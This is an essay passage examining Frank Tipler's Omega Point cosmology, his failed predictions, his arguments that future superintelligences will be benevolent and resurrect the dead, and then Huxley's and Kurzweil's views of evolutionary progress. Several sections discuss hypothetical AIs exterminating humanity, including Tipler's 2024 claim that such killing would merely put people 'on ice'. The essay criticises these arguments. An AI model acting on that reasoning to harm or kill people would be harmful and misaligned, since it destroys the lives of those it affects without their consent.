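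Misner had wanted to explain the early universe in this way, but gave up when he realised how improbable such a sequence is. Left to itself, a collapsing universe would almost certainly not flatten so far in one direction and then switch to another at the right moment. Tipler's answer is that living beings will make it do so. The equations of a collapsing universe are chaotic, meaning that tiny changes now make enormous differences later, as in the weather. Experimenters had already used small nudges to steer chaotic systems in the laboratory into unlikely states. A civilisation that occupied the whole universe might steer its collapse in the same way.

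Life would have to take over the whole universe just to survive, because event horizons would otherwise form and trap it in a shrinking region. In a later paper, Tipler compared this expansion to a horde of locusts. He had in mind about a billion billion (10¹⁸) years before the universe reached its greatest size, so life would not have to spread quickly.

The steering is the most speculative part of Tipler's proposal. A laboratory experimenter can measure a system from outside, but his engineers would be part of the system they were steering. Tipler also needed one particular stage of the collapse to be chaotic. He admitted that nobody knew whether it was, but predicted that it would be.

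### Infinitely many thoughts in a finite time

Suppose now that life has succeeded and everything stays in contact. The universe still has only a finite time left. Let t be the time remaining before the final singularity, and suppose minds speed up so that they have A/t thoughts per second, where A is a constant. The number of thoughts between an earlier moment, when the remaining time is a, and a later one, when it is b, is

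∫ (A/t) dt, taken from b to a, = A ln(a/b).

As b shrinks towards zero, this number grows without limit. Each halving of the remaining time adds the same amount, A ln 2. If the inhabitants have a million thoughts in the first half of their last year, they have another million in the next quarter, a million in the eighth after that, and so on. They therefore have infinitely many thoughts before the year ends. Yudkowsky's calculation about computers that design faster computers also fits infinitely many steps into a finite time.

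For the total amount of thinking to be infinite, its rate has to rise steeply enough to make up for the shrinking time. If the rate were A/√t, where t is the time left before the end, thinking would become infinitely fast at the end, but the total from t = a onward would be finite (2A√a).

Energy is the next difficulty. At temperature T, permanently storing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. In his 1989 paper Tipler mistakenly had this minimum falling as the temperature rises, but he corrected the slip in the book. Near the final singularity the temperature goes to infinity, and so does the energy needed to store each bit. Dyson's thinkers can live on less and less energy, but Tipler's need a supply that grows faster than the energy required per bit.

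In Tipler's model, life draws its energy from the universe's uneven collapse. Radiation is hotter in the direction in which the universe is shrinking, and this temperature difference can do work, as it does in a power station. The energy ultimately comes from gravity. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, explains that gravitational energy is negative and exactly balances all the positive energy in a closed universe. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy approaches minus infinity, so the energy available for other uses can grow without limit while the total stays at zero.

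According to the formulas in the 1994 book, the energy available to life grows faster than the energy needed to store each bit. During the flattening, the available energy grows as 1/t, where t is the remaining time, and the average temperature grows as 1/t^(1/3). The energy needed per bit is proportional to the temperature, so the number of bits life can store grows as 1/t^(2/3). When the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 1,000, life has 1,000 times as much energy, each bit requires 10 times as much, and life can store 100 times as many bits.

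Life also needs somewhere to keep the information. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information I can fit into a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2),

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. While the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 1,000, E grows by a factor of 1,000 and the average radius falls by a factor of 10, so the limit rises by a factor of 100. It keeps pace with what life can afford. The storage cannot consist of brains or silicon chips, because the heat breaks up all molecules long before the end. Tipler proposed storing information in waves that travel round the universe itself, so on his theory the last minds can't have biological bodies.

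The arithmetic works, but the total is infinite only if the halvings never end. Physicists have no tested theory for times shorter than the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. From one year before the end down to the Planck time, the remaining time halves only about 169 times. At a million thoughts per halving, that makes about 169 million thoughts. Tipler accepts that nearly all the computation would happen when the universe is smaller than the Planck length, the corresponding limit for distance. He told Horgan that physicists solved the problem of quantum gravity in the 1960s, and that their solution lets ordinary physics apply arbitrarily close to the final singularity. Most physicists consider the problem unsolved.

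### The predictions of 1994

In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler assumed that life will last to the end of time and worked out what the universe must be like if it does. Frank Birtel, a mathematician and sympathetic reader of Tipler, observed in *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory* (1995) that the condition Tipler imposes on the universe amounts to this assumption. The argument at that stage therefore gave no reason to believe that life will survive.

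Late in his book, Tipler calls himself an atheist and writes, "I do not even believe in the Omega Point." He thought the theory had a very good chance of being right, but said that its only support so far was its beauty. The philosopher Graham Oppy, who quotes the passage in *Colonising the Galaxies*, contrasts it with the book's first page, which tells bereaved readers to take comfort because modern physics promises a resurrection of the dead. Oppy fairly complains that people who stopped halfway would get the wrong idea of what Tipler believed.

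But Tipler made predictions that observers could check. The table gives masses in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit slightly larger than the mass of a proton. The Hubble constant measures how fast galaxies recede per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light-years) of distance.

| Quantity | Tipler's prediction in 1994 | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the top quark | 185 ± 20 GeV | about 173 GeV |
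| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 GeV | about 125 GeV |
| Hubble constant | at most 45 km/s per megaparsec | about 67 to 73, depending on the method |
| Shape of space | closed, but very nearly flat | too nearly flat to tell |
| Expansion | slows down, then reverses | speeding up |

Tipler's prediction of the top quark's mass was a success, though not a very impressive one. By the book's own account, earlier experiments would have found the particle if its mass were below about 110 GeV, and indirect evidence put it below 200 GeV. Tipler's range covered 35 of the remaining 90 GeV, so a blind guess of the same width would have had roughly a two in five chance of being right.

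Tipler's prediction of the Higgs boson's mass clearly failed. The particle, which physicists at the Large Hadron Collider discovered in 2012, has a mass 95 GeV below his central value, a gap nearly five times his margin of error. He had assumed that the laws of physics would favor life's survival. Before the heat destroyed all molecules, life would have to move its information into the waves, and for that it had to slow the collapse. A heavier Higgs boson would make this easier, so Tipler chose the greatest mass that known physics seemed to allow, along with the corresponding top quark mass.

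The prediction for the Hubble constant failed for a different reason. In an appendix Tipler set a looser limit of 55 and called a value below 45 probable. A nearly flat universe that contains only matter has an age of

age = 2 / (3 × Hubble constant).

Tipler inferred from the ages of stars that the universe was at least 12 billion years old, and more probably 15 billion. For those ages, the formula gives Hubble constants of about 54 and 43, close to his two limits. But the formula holds only if gravity has been slowing the expansion all along. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up, which allows a universe nearly 14 billion years old to have a Hubble constant of around 70.

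Tipler also predicted that the ripples in the early universe would be equally strong on all scales. The rival theory of inflation predicted nearly the same pattern, so finding it would have done little to favour his theory, and satellites later measured a small departure from exact equality. He also predicted a limit on how fast the number of possible particle states can grow as energy goes to infinity, but no accelerator could ever settle whether that limit holds.

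The best-known criticism came before most of these results. The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed the book in *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" and the product of an imagination free from the normal constraints of science and philosophy. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a survey of scientific work on the far future, describes the review as very strong and sometimes unwarranted. Ellis was right to object to the way Tipler advertised his conclusions. But Tipler took a scientific risk by publishing the mass of an undiscovered particle with a margin of error, so "pseudoscience" is an odd word for his prediction, even though it turned out to be false.

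The physicist David Deutsch, Tipler's most valuable ally, defended the cosmology in 1997 while rejecting the theology. By 2011 he too had concluded that observations had ruled the cosmology out.

### The later proof

Tipler responded with the stronger claim that the laws of physics require life to survive to the end of time. He argued this in papers from about 2000 onwards, at greatest length in *Reports on Progress in Physics* in 2005. If he is right, nobody has to assume that life will last, and his theory supplies the strongest possible version of the direction premise.

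The proof starts from Stephen Hawking's work on black holes. He showed that they slowly evaporate, and argued that one that evaporated completely would destroy the information about everything that had fallen into it. This would violate unitarity, the principle of quantum mechanics that the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time. In a universe that expanded for ever, every black hole would evaporate completely. Tipler concludes that the universe must end before any black hole does, and so must recollapse.

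Next he uses the Bekenstein bound. If the final singularity had event horizons, the radius in the formula would be that of a horizon shrinking to zero, so the universe's information and entropy would also shrink to zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this drop in entropy, so the final singularity has no event horizons and is therefore a single point.

For the last step of his argument, which brings in life, Tipler's *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography* cites a result by the mathematician Malcolm MacCallum that closed universes ending in a single point have "measure zero". This means that a universe picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. Tipler says the universe could not reach such an ending by luck, because the second law of thermodynamics makes systems evolve towards more probable states. But if living beings need a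 single-point ending to survive and are steering the universe towards it, he argues, it becomes the most probable ending. He concludes that living beings must exist all the way to the end.

Each step has a serious weakness. At a conference, the astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler that many physicists, himself included, did not accept Hawking's argument about lost information. Hawking gave it up in 2004. Even if information can never be lost, it is more natural to suppose that it escapes from black holes than that they never finish evaporating. *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, by Tipler and four co-authors, cites a calculation that information could leak out during evaporation. Tipler replies that every other solution needs new laws of physics and that his does not. Needing no new laws is a reason to take a proposal seriously, but it does not prove the proposal correct.

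Another problem is that the second step of Tipler's argument requires the Bekenstein bound to force information to zero near a singularity with event horizons. Tipler (2007), in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model*, acknowledges that Bekenstein came to accept a new version of the bound, by the physicist Raphael Bousso, which does not do this. Tipler thinks Bekenstein's original version is correct.

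Ellis and David Coule argued that near any final singularity the correct limit on information depends only on the size of the universe, and so falls to zero as the universe shrinks, with or without event horizons. Storage could then never become infinite, and Tipler's Omega Point would be impossible. Tipler replied in *Genesis* that a limit of this form would violate the second law of thermodynamics at a temperature equivalent to about 50,000 GeV, far below the energies at which physicists expect known laws to fail. This is a good reply to Ellis and Coule, but it doesn't defend the step in his own argument that Bousso's version of the limit challenges.

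The strangest step is the inference that life must guide the collapse, because a single-point ending is certain yet improbable without life. The more improbable that ending is without life, the more reason there is to doubt the earlier steps that were supposed to make it certain. Similarly, a mathematician who proved that a coin would land on its edge a thousand times in a row would do better to look for a mistake in her proof than to conclude that something was guiding the coin.

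Tipler presents all this as a return of purpose to science. Because of unitarity, physicists can in principle calculate the past from the future as well as the future from the past. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* he calls this teleology, and describes the survival of life as one of the goals of the universe. But calculating backwards does not turn the later state into a goal. Someone who knew where the balls on a billiard table came to rest, and had a complete record of the heat and sound they gave off, could work out where they started, but no ball was trying to reach its resting place. A purpose, as an earlier section described it, gives a process some tendency to find a way round obstacles, whereas unitarity holds just as well in a universe where all life dies.

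Tipler is more careful than Teilhard in not claiming that the fossil record shows evolution heading towards intelligence. He agrees with Simpson, Dobzhansky and Mayr that natural selection has no foresight and was extremely unlikely to produce intelligent life. He cites an estimate by the biologist Francisco Ayala that puts the chance, on a planet that already has single-celled life, below one in 10 to the power of a million. Only the condition at the end of time makes the rise of intelligence inevitable in his system. If the proof fails, his own view of biology leaves the direction premise with very little support.

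### Acceleration and the chance of a recollapse

Tipler acknowledged in 2007 that if the expansion of the universe accelerates forever, life will die out and his entire theory is false. He therefore needed something to stop the acceleration, and he again proposed that life would do it.

He attributes the acceleration to a leftover positive energy in empty space, which he links to the universe's excess of matter over antimatter. He predicts that our descendants will learn to convert matter entirely into energy. They will have a strong motive, because turning hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, releases only 0.7% of its mass. As they convert matter, the leftover energy of space will disappear, the acceleration will stop, and the universe will recollapse.

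This has to happen everywhere, but in an accelerating universe our descendants can travel no farther than about 10 billion light-years. Tipler concludes that other civilisations must exist, about one for each region of that size, and that all of them will burn their matter too. He says we cannot see them because the light reaching us from such distances left before they evolved. The original theory needed one civilisation to take control of the universe, whereas the repaired theory needs many civilisations, none of them observed, to burn their matter without being able to coordinate.

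In 2024 Tipler told Horgan that most of the predictions in his book were wrong because he had "stupidly" put the acceleration in the contracting phase of the universe instead of the expanding one. He called this "the worst mistake of my life". To get acceleration during the contraction, he had assumed an unusual link between gravity and the Higgs field, which he now dismisses as nonsense. He believes he could and should have predicted the accelerating expansion that astronomers found in 1998.

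The admission is honest, and the book did say that the universe must accelerate at some stage. But Tipler now says that acceleration during the expansion is necessary, because it allows life from a single source to take over the universe. He moved the acceleration from the contraction to the expansion only after it was observed, so the observation lends his theory little support.

Tipler also told Horgan that the investor Peter Thiel had paid for an apparatus to test another consequence. Tipler believes that the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang is not ordinary light but a related field, which would pass more easily through certain filters. In one version of the test, a thin layer of graphite should let through 39% more of this radiation than standard physics predicts. He says he has seen the expected signal every time. If other laboratories confirmed the result, it would be a remarkable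 discovery about the early universe, but it would not show whether the universe will recollapse.

Evidence about the recollapse has to come from dark energy, which is whatever causes the expansion of the universe to accelerate. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, whose density stays the same as space grows. Because matter thins out, a cosmological constant would increasingly dominate and the expansion would never stop. In March 2025, researchers with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. The strength of the evidence depended on which other observations they combined with their own, and it fell short of the usual standard for a discovery.

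Weakening dark energy makes a recollapse more plausible but does not by itself imply one. The expansion would reverse only if dark energy became negative, or if it faded almost completely in a closed universe. In 2025 the physicist Henry Tye and two colleagues fitted recent data with a model in which dark energy becomes negative. Their model gives the universe a total lifespan of about 33 billion years, with roughly 20 billion remaining.

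That would be far too soon for the plan in Tipler's book. The plan requires the universe to grow by a factor of about 340,000 before it starts to contract, so that light can later circle it in every direction before the heat destroys all molecules. A recollapse caused by dark energy fading on its own would also contradict his later papers, in which living beings cause the collapse by burning matter. Even if the timing were right, Tipler would still need a universe that ends without event horizons. Almost all closed universes end with them, and the collapse would then cut any universe-wide civilisation into isolated pieces and destroy them.

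## Tipler's reasons for thinking superintelligence must be good

Even if the universe ended as Tipler's theory requires, the last minds in it might not care about anyone who lived before them. Tipler has given three reasons to think that they would. In 1994 he argued that they would bring every human being back to life. In 2012 he argued that every rational machine must share the ethics of science. In 2024 he said that machines that wiped out humanity would regard the extinction as temporary, because they could restore everyone later.

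None of these arguments implies that humans will go on living as they do now. In his 1994 book, Tipler calls the extinction of *Homo sapiens* a logically necessary consequence of eternal progress. Human brains can store only a limited amount and follow only fairly simple arguments, so if progress never stops, the most advanced minds must one day belong to another species. He guessed that machines would come next. Apart from the deaths of individual people, he considered the end of the species an evil only for "a limited value system", because he thought what matters is that someone thinks and feels, whatever their body. This alone would be the successor view, but Tipler also promises that the people who die will come back.

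### How the dead would return

Tipler uses the word "emulation" for a simulation so exact that it matches the original in every physical detail. To show that emulating a person is possible, he uses the Bekenstein bound from the previous section. For a mass of M kilograms and a radius of R metres, it comes to roughly

I ≤ 3 × 10⁴³ × M × R bits.

A person who weighs at most 100 kilograms fits inside a sphere with a radius of one metre, so 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits are enough to describe anybody completely. Because each bit doubles the number of possible states, a human being could be in at most about 10^(10⁴⁵) states, a huge but finite number.

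The minds of the far future could therefore raise the dead. If enough light and other traces of the past reached them, they could reconstruct particular people. If not, they could run every possible human being, including everyone who ever lived. Tipler calls this brute-force resurrection. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine from copying an arbitrary unknown state, but this method doesn't require copying, because a machine can produce every possible state without identifying the right one. To include everyone's surroundings, the minds could run every possible version of the visible universe, of which Tipler counts 10^(10¹²³).

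He expects there to be enough computing power for this only in the last tiny fraction of a second before the final singularity. The dead would experience no time between dying and waking up. Their simulated bodies would feel solid and could be young and healthy.

By then, Tipler argues, even extravagant generosity would cost almost nothing. He imagines giving each resurrected person a private universe:

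10^(10⁴⁵) × 10^(10¹²³) = 10^(10⁴⁵ + 10¹²³) ≈ 10^(10¹²³).

Tipler concludes that this requires no measurably greater capacity, but the capacity required grows by a factor of 10^(10⁴⁵), and only its exponent stays nearly the same. His conclusion holds for a different reason. If computing power grows without limit, any fixed amount of computation eventually becomes a negligible share of it, so generous minds would only have to wait a little longer.

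### Why they would want to

The first motive Tipler attributes to future life is curiosity. He thinks life near the end of the universe will need total knowledge to survive, and will therefore simulate every past that could have led to its present. Biologists who try to recreate the first living things are doing something similar on a small scale.

Oppy replies in *Colonising the Galaxies* that it is hard to see why the owners of such computers would bother to emulate people who actually lived. This may underrate curiosity, since many people spend years tracing ancestors they will never meet. But someone can be curious about people without caring what happens to them. If emulated people are alive, as Tipler believes, a historian who reran the Battle of the Somme to understand it would kill the soldiers who died in it a second time, and she could switch off the survivors once she had her answer.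 Tipler accepts that raising people and letting them live for ever are separate matters, and he gives other reasons for expecting that they will live for ever.

One reason is that doing good would take hardly more resources than doing evil, so Tipler thinks we can count on the good, "especially if the Person making the choice is basically good". The last clause assumes what he needs to prove, and his argument is stronger without it. Suppose a mind values a resurrected life at b and the resources the life requires at c. It will resurrect the person if b is greater than c, so as c falls towards zero, any positive b is enough. Tipler then needs to assume only slight kindness, the sort that would lead a billionaire to spend a penny to save a stranger.

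But the trace has to be there, because if b is zero, helping isn't worthwhile however few resources it takes. Most people could move a snail off a garden path with almost no effort, and most don't. Abundant resources would also make cruelty easy for anyone who enjoyed it. Besides, the resources needed are negligible only near the end of time. A superintelligence built this century would have limited resources, and humans would be using land and energy that it might want.

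Tipler's most serious argument comes from game theory. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that selfish players who expect to meet again often do best by cooperating. Suppose two traders each gain 3 in every round in which both are honest. A trader who cheats gains 5 once, but his partner then stops trusting him, and he gains only 1 in each later round. If w is the probability of another round, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

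3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which means w ≥ 1/2.

Tipler expects the last minds to be immortal and in contact with everyone else, so w, the probability that two players meet again, would be very close to 1, and cooperation would easily outperform defection. He concludes that these minds would adopt "cheap" altruism, helping everybody whenever help takes few resources. Deleting the resurrected dead would break this rule.

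The calculation depends on the victim's power to stop cooperating. If a trader can cheat the same partner for ever, he gains 5 in every round, and cheating is better whatever w is. The resurrected dead would be such partners, since Tipler himself says that they could neither pay for their immortality nor enforce it. Axelrod's result therefore gives the powerful a reason to treat each other well, but not to look after people inside their computers.

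Tipler could answer that a general habit of kindness is simpler than working out who can retaliate. He also uses the economist Gary Becker's definition of an altruist as someone who treats another person's welfare as an end in itself and becomes happier when that person does. Tipler equates this altruism with the selfless love that the New Testament attributes to God. The theologian and philosopher Mutschler (1995), in *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, objects that an act chosen for strategic reasons is not good, because goodness means doing what is right for its own sake. He is right about strategic acts, but a strategy can give rise to real love. Parental care evolved because it spread the parents' genes, yet parents love their children for the children's own sake. However, a superintelligence could easily tell who is able to retaliate, so a habit of kindness to everyone would save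 it very little effort.

Tipler admits that his argument for immortality is not rigorous. He claims rigour only for the converse, that if we receive immortality, it will be because the Omega Point loves us. Even this is doubtful, since it is possible to preserve something for ever without loving it, as a collector might preserve butterflies.

Deutsch defended the cosmology in 1997 but disputed what Tipler inferred about the motives of its inhabitants. There is good reason to separate the two, because physics can limit what people can do, but what they want also depends on what they come to believe about right and wrong. A medieval monk who learned how much energy a modern city uses would still not know whether its people kept slaves. Tipler told Horgan that, like Deutsch, he hates the idea of a static utopia and thinks a good society must always advance. If its morality advances too, he has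 even less basis for predicting its charity from the economics of the 1990s.

### Who is included

If Tipler is right, his theory satisfies the inclusion premise more fully than almost any other, since it covers the dead as well as the living. The exception is people whom the Omega Point judges irretrievably evil, who may stay dead. Others would go through a purgatory that removed their faults. Tipler supports this with the economists' "Rotten Kid Theorem", under which a selfish child does best by treating his siblings well if a generous parent controls the money. The theorem might explain how resurrected enemies could live in peace, but it assumes that the parent is generous.

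Tipler doesn't expect eternal life for cockroaches and flies, although emulating them would take even less computation than emulating humans. He argues that human minds could, with enough time and memory, solve any problem that a computer can solve, whereas a fly with more memory would only repeat itself. Pets would return because their owners want them. So even on his own account, being easy to emulate is not enough, and future minds might exclude humans as he excludes flies. Tipler can fairly reply that no computer belongs to a higher class than one that can solve every solvable problem. But a superintelligence need not use that criterion, and it might care only about minds quick enough to interest it.

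### Whether a copy is the same person

Oppy also argues that Tipler confuses things with representations of them. A perfect emulation of a person represents someone made of flesh and blood, but the computer contains no flesh and blood and, he thinks, nobody conscious. Tipler replies that emulated people could carry out every test of their own existence that we can. Philosophers disagree about this, and some share Tipler's view. Chalmers, in his reply to the 2012 symposium on his own work, maintains that biological and non-biological systems that function in the same way are equally conscious.

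A conscious copy of a person might still be someone else. The philosopher Antony Flew said that punishing a replica for Flew's sins would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for what the other had done. Tipler answers that the law treats a copied word-processing program as the same program. But a program's owner can delete one of two copies without losing anything, whereas two copies of a woman, awake in separate rooms, would each have reason to object to being deleted. At a conference in 1990, Flew conceded that if such emulations were going to exist, it would be reasonable to extend the word "person" to cover them, and to care about one's own emulation as one cares about oneself tomorrow.

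Mutschler's objection applies specifically to brute force. A computer that runs every possible person would produce him even if he had never lived, so his actual life would make no difference to the result. It would produce a man with all his memories, another who remembered a different wedding, and countless others, with nothing to identify the real one. Tipler replies that in his interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible person exists in some branch of reality. The other men would then have histories of their own, but Mutschler's history would still make no difference to the result. Reconstructing people from traces would answer the objection, if the traces could be separated from the background noise.

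### An ethics built into science

Tipler (2012) wrote *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* for the symposium on Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He argues that the laws of physics make the technological singularity inevitable, and that an ethical system built into rationality will prevent AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". He adds that the singularity is good because life of any sort can survive only if it happens.

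Chalmers deferred to physicists on the physics but questioned the last steps of the argument for inevitability. Even if the universe needed minds without carbon-based bodies to guide its collapse, those minds would not have to be artificial, and Tipler had not shown that they would need more than human intelligence. If the collapse needs guiding only billions of years from now, the physics does not require a superintelligence this century. Life of some sort could also survive even if every human died.

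Tipler therefore relies on the ethical argument to protect humans. It has five steps:

1. Science works only if scientists obey moral rules, above all honesty. He takes these rules from a passage by the physicist Richard Feynman.
2. All rational thought depends on the same rules.
3. A machine with human-level intelligence must therefore contain them.
4. Destroying other rational beings would make the required honesty impossible.
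5. So rational machines will not destroy humanity.

Tipler sketched the beginning of this argument in 1994. He observed that science suffers when people impose theories by force, and blamed the Inquisition's treatment of Galileo for Italy's loss of its scientific lead. He suggested that one might derive all the moral rules of everyday life from a single rule against using force in this way. He still accepted then that nobody can derive a command from a statement of fact, but by 2012 he was calling the distinction between values and facts nonsense.

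The first step is largely true. A laboratory whose members fake their results will not learn much, and Mutschler agrees that communication between researchers would collapse without some morality. But he distinguishes an ethic that physics presupposes from one that it contains. According to him, the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas had already found that basing ethics on the rules of discussion yields only a formal framework, without any ranking of what is worth pursuing. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had to report their measurements to each other honestly, but their honesty did not settle whether anyone should drop the bombs.

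lukeprog (2012), in *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, opened a discussion of the symposium on LessWrong, and Tipler's paper did badly there. A commenter called gwern compared the move from science to universal ethics with noticing that rational people look both ways before crossing the street, and then declaring this a moral principle that all future AIs will obey. The rule is useful to someone who wants to cross safely. Likewise, honest record-keeping is useful to anyone who wants the truth, including a poisoner who is working out the right dose.

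Tipler also asked what a computer program is, if not a series of imperative sentences. Gwern replied that it can equally be a mathematical function or a proof, and another user, torekp, added that it might be all of these at once. Torekp was right, but this doesn't help Tipler much, because an imperative such as "Add two to the total" isn't a moral one.

Gwern then challenged Tipler's supporters to find any morality in AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that could pursue any goal with unlimited computing power. Will_Newsome objected that nobody can build AIXI, so it doesn't prove that a working AI could lack ethics. The objection is fair, but Tipler claims that an AI without this morality would not be an AI at all, so he must show why every working design has to include it.

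The fourth step fails even if the machine is completely honest. A rule that scientists must be honest with their colleagues doesn't determine how many colleagues they should have. Gwern made the related point that a rule that requires other people to exist cannot be an ethics for all rational beings, since a rational being might be alone. A superintelligence could also keep other machines as colleagues and do without humans.

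Tipler's best reply would be that truth-seekers need critics. Nobody can be sure of finding all their own mistakes, and a mind that killed everyone who thought differently would lose a source of correction. That is a good reason for a scientist to value other minds, but a much weaker reason for a superintelligence to value human ones, because it could build far better critics than us.

A user named Incorrect raised the simplest objection, that humans kill each other. Tipler could reply only that the killers are irrational, and then, as Incorrect remarked, we had better hope that nobody builds an irrational AI. Tipler's own description of human beings strengthens the objection. He says that our brains contain the ethics of science, but that we don't always use it and produce sham science when we don't. If people can set this ethics aside, he needs to explain why a machine could not. A later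 defender of Tipler in the same thread conceded that individuals and groups can "go rogue", and insisted only that life as a whole cannot choose to wipe itself out, which would not protect the people that rogue individuals or groups harm.

Finally, Tipler compares AIs to our children, who try to keep their parents alive if the burden isn't too great. Many children do, but they love their parents because of human biology and years of being cared for. A machine has neither by default. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar comparison, likening conflict between humans and machines to conflict between generations. Chalmers's response to Hanson rightly applies to both comparisons: if the machines' values differ from ours, evidence about human behaviour tells us little about theirs. Engineers might succeed in giving an AI something like a child's affection, but that affection would then come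 from their work and not from rationality.

### Humanity "on ice"

In 2024, Horgan asked Tipler whether he was worried that AI might destroy us. Tipler said he was not, although superhuman AIs could exterminate humanity if they wished. He argued that they would know from the laws of physics that they could resurrect us whenever they liked, so they would regard killing us as putting us "on ice until they've sorted things out" rather than as extermination. He added that anyone who kills a person and can resurrect him has a moral obligation to do so.

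This is very different from the assurance in the 2012 paper that AIs would be unable to destroy humanity. The two statements are consistent only if a temporary death doesn't count as destruction, and few readers of that paper would have guessed that it allowed for everyone's death.

If resurrection were certain, the idea would have some force. Surgical patients are unconscious for hours, and nobody calls that killing, because they wake up. On Tipler's theory everyone would wake up as well, with no sense of having waited, in better health and among their families. Death would then do much less harm than it seems to do now. It would still do some harm, because people would lose the lives they were in the middle of, and nobody would have asked for their consent. Even if whoever killed them had a duty to resurrect them, that duty wouldn't make the killing permissible.

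The duty would not guarantee the rebuilding either, because machines might fail to do their duty and the dead could not complain. According to Tipler's book, even rough copies of the dead will not be possible for thousands of years, and exact copies will have to wait until the last instants of the universe. If an AI killed everyone in 2040, the job of resurrecting them would therefore fall to its remote descendants.

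An AI's knowledge of physics might also lead it to the opposite conclusion. Tipler assumes that a well-informed AI would agree with his cosmology, but observations so far give it little reason to. If the universe keeps expanding, the unlimited computing power he needs for resurrection will never exist, and an AI that understood this would know that the people it killed would not be resurrected.

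## Secular accounts of evolution as progress: Huxley, Kurzweil and Wright

Tipler's hopes depend on how the universe will end, whereas Julian Huxley, Ray Kurzweil and Robert Wright argued from the history of life and technology, so no measurement of dark energy could refute them. None of their arguments requires a God who guides evolution. They disagree about how far this history determines the future, and each admits that things could go badly wrong.

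### Huxley and the business of evolution

Huxley writes in *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in *Ethics in Progress* in 2015) that the universe is becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. This sounds like Teilhard, but taken literally it means only that the universe contains people who understand some of it. That does not make the universe itself conscious, just as a village cannot read because one villager has learned to. Huxley does not try to show that anything larger than a person is conscious.

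Huxley compares humanity to a man who suddenly finds himself "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", a job he never asked for and cannot refuse. He means that people already determine the future of life on Earth, whether or not they know it. A farmer who clears a forest decides which birds will live there, even if he is thinking only about wheat. Humanity's job is to realise human possibilities as fully as possible, and Huxley proposes the name "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity as a whole can do this. The essay recommends better education, more beautiful towns, limits on population growth and the teaching of spiritual experience, but it does not discuss thinking machines.

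Huxley (1957), in *New Bottles For New Wine*, divides evolution into three sectors. Lifeless matter changes through physical interaction, living things through natural selection, and human societies through the knowledge and habits that people pass on. Each method works faster than the one before. He estimates that a major cultural change took about a million years in the early Old Stone Age, 10,000 years near its end, and about a century in historic times, while his own age had at least one every decade.

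Huxley thought that complexity increases in all three sectors as evolution proceeds, and that living things gain control over their surroundings and independence from them. *Evolution*, an American Scientist review of his best-known book on biology, gives this control and independence as his provisional test of biological progress. He thought that capacities for knowledge, emotion and purpose grow later, and that humans also come to appreciate values.

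Huxley measured evolutionary progress by the highest level any living thing has reached, not the average. By the same standard, a country makes progress in music when it produces its first great composer, even if most people there sing no better than before. This makes his claim much easier to defend, because he accepted that most lines of descent make no progress. They specialise, as horses did, and reach a dead end. Insects breathe through air tubes, which limit the size of their bodies and therefore of their brains, and Huxley wrote that even ants had not advanced for nearly fifty million years.

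Huxley said nobody has a right to see a cosmic purpose or divine intention in evolutionary progress. He thought natural selection made progress in some lineages practically unavoidable, but accidents decided which ones. Without the catastrophe at the end of the Cretaceous period, mammals would not have replaced the reptiles so completely, and a virus that killed every human would almost certainly end any hope of major progress on Earth.

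Julian Huxley still regarded some further human progress as certain, though it would need human effort. His brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, mocked belief in inevitable progress as the hope of getting something for nothing. Julian answered that human effort is one of the causes of the progress he expected. Similarly, a family with a full larder is sure to eat tonight, although somebody has to cook.

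He supported the value premise by asking readers to judge by results. He thought a world with antelopes and songbirds was plainly better than one with only worms and polyps, and that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony was worth more than anything an animal has done. Most people would agree. But he also said that every rise makes a deeper fall possible, and a measure that records only the highest level of good leaves this out. By that measure, a civilisation that composed better symphonies than ever would count as progress even if it kept most of its people as slaves.

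Huxley's idea of "directing evolution" also included eugenics, the selective breeding of people, which he wrote could certainly improve humanity's inherited mental powers. SF Encyclopedia's *Huxley, Julian* adds that in 1941 he predicted that eugenics would become part of the religion of the future, and suggested that black people were slightly less intelligent on average than white people. It also says that he avoided mixing eugenics with racism after the war. If humanity is to be the managing director of evolution, the outcome depends heavily on who makes the decisions and what they believe about other people.

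### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil made the machine the next stage of evolution. *The Singularity Is Near* opens with the chapter *The Six Epochs* (2005), in which he describes evolution as a process that creates patterns of increasing order. According to SuperSummary's *The Singularity Is Near*, a study guide, he defines order as information that fits a purpose, and distinguishes it from complexity. A page of random letters is harder to describe than a recipe for bread, but only the recipe is useful to a baker. He divides the history of order into six epochs:

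1. Physics and chemistry, when atomic structures hold information.
2. Biology, when DNA holds it.
3. Brains, which hold it in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology, which holds it in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. "The Universe Wakes Up", when intelligence spreads through space and saturates matter and energy with knowledge.

Each epoch produces the means of starting the next. DNA builds brains, and brains design computers. Kurzweil calls the resulting acceleration the law of accelerating returns, and in 2005 he believed that the rate of progress was doubling every ten years. If one unit is a year of progress at the rate of 2000, the total over the following T years is

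∫ 2^(t/10) dt, taken from 0 to T, = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1).

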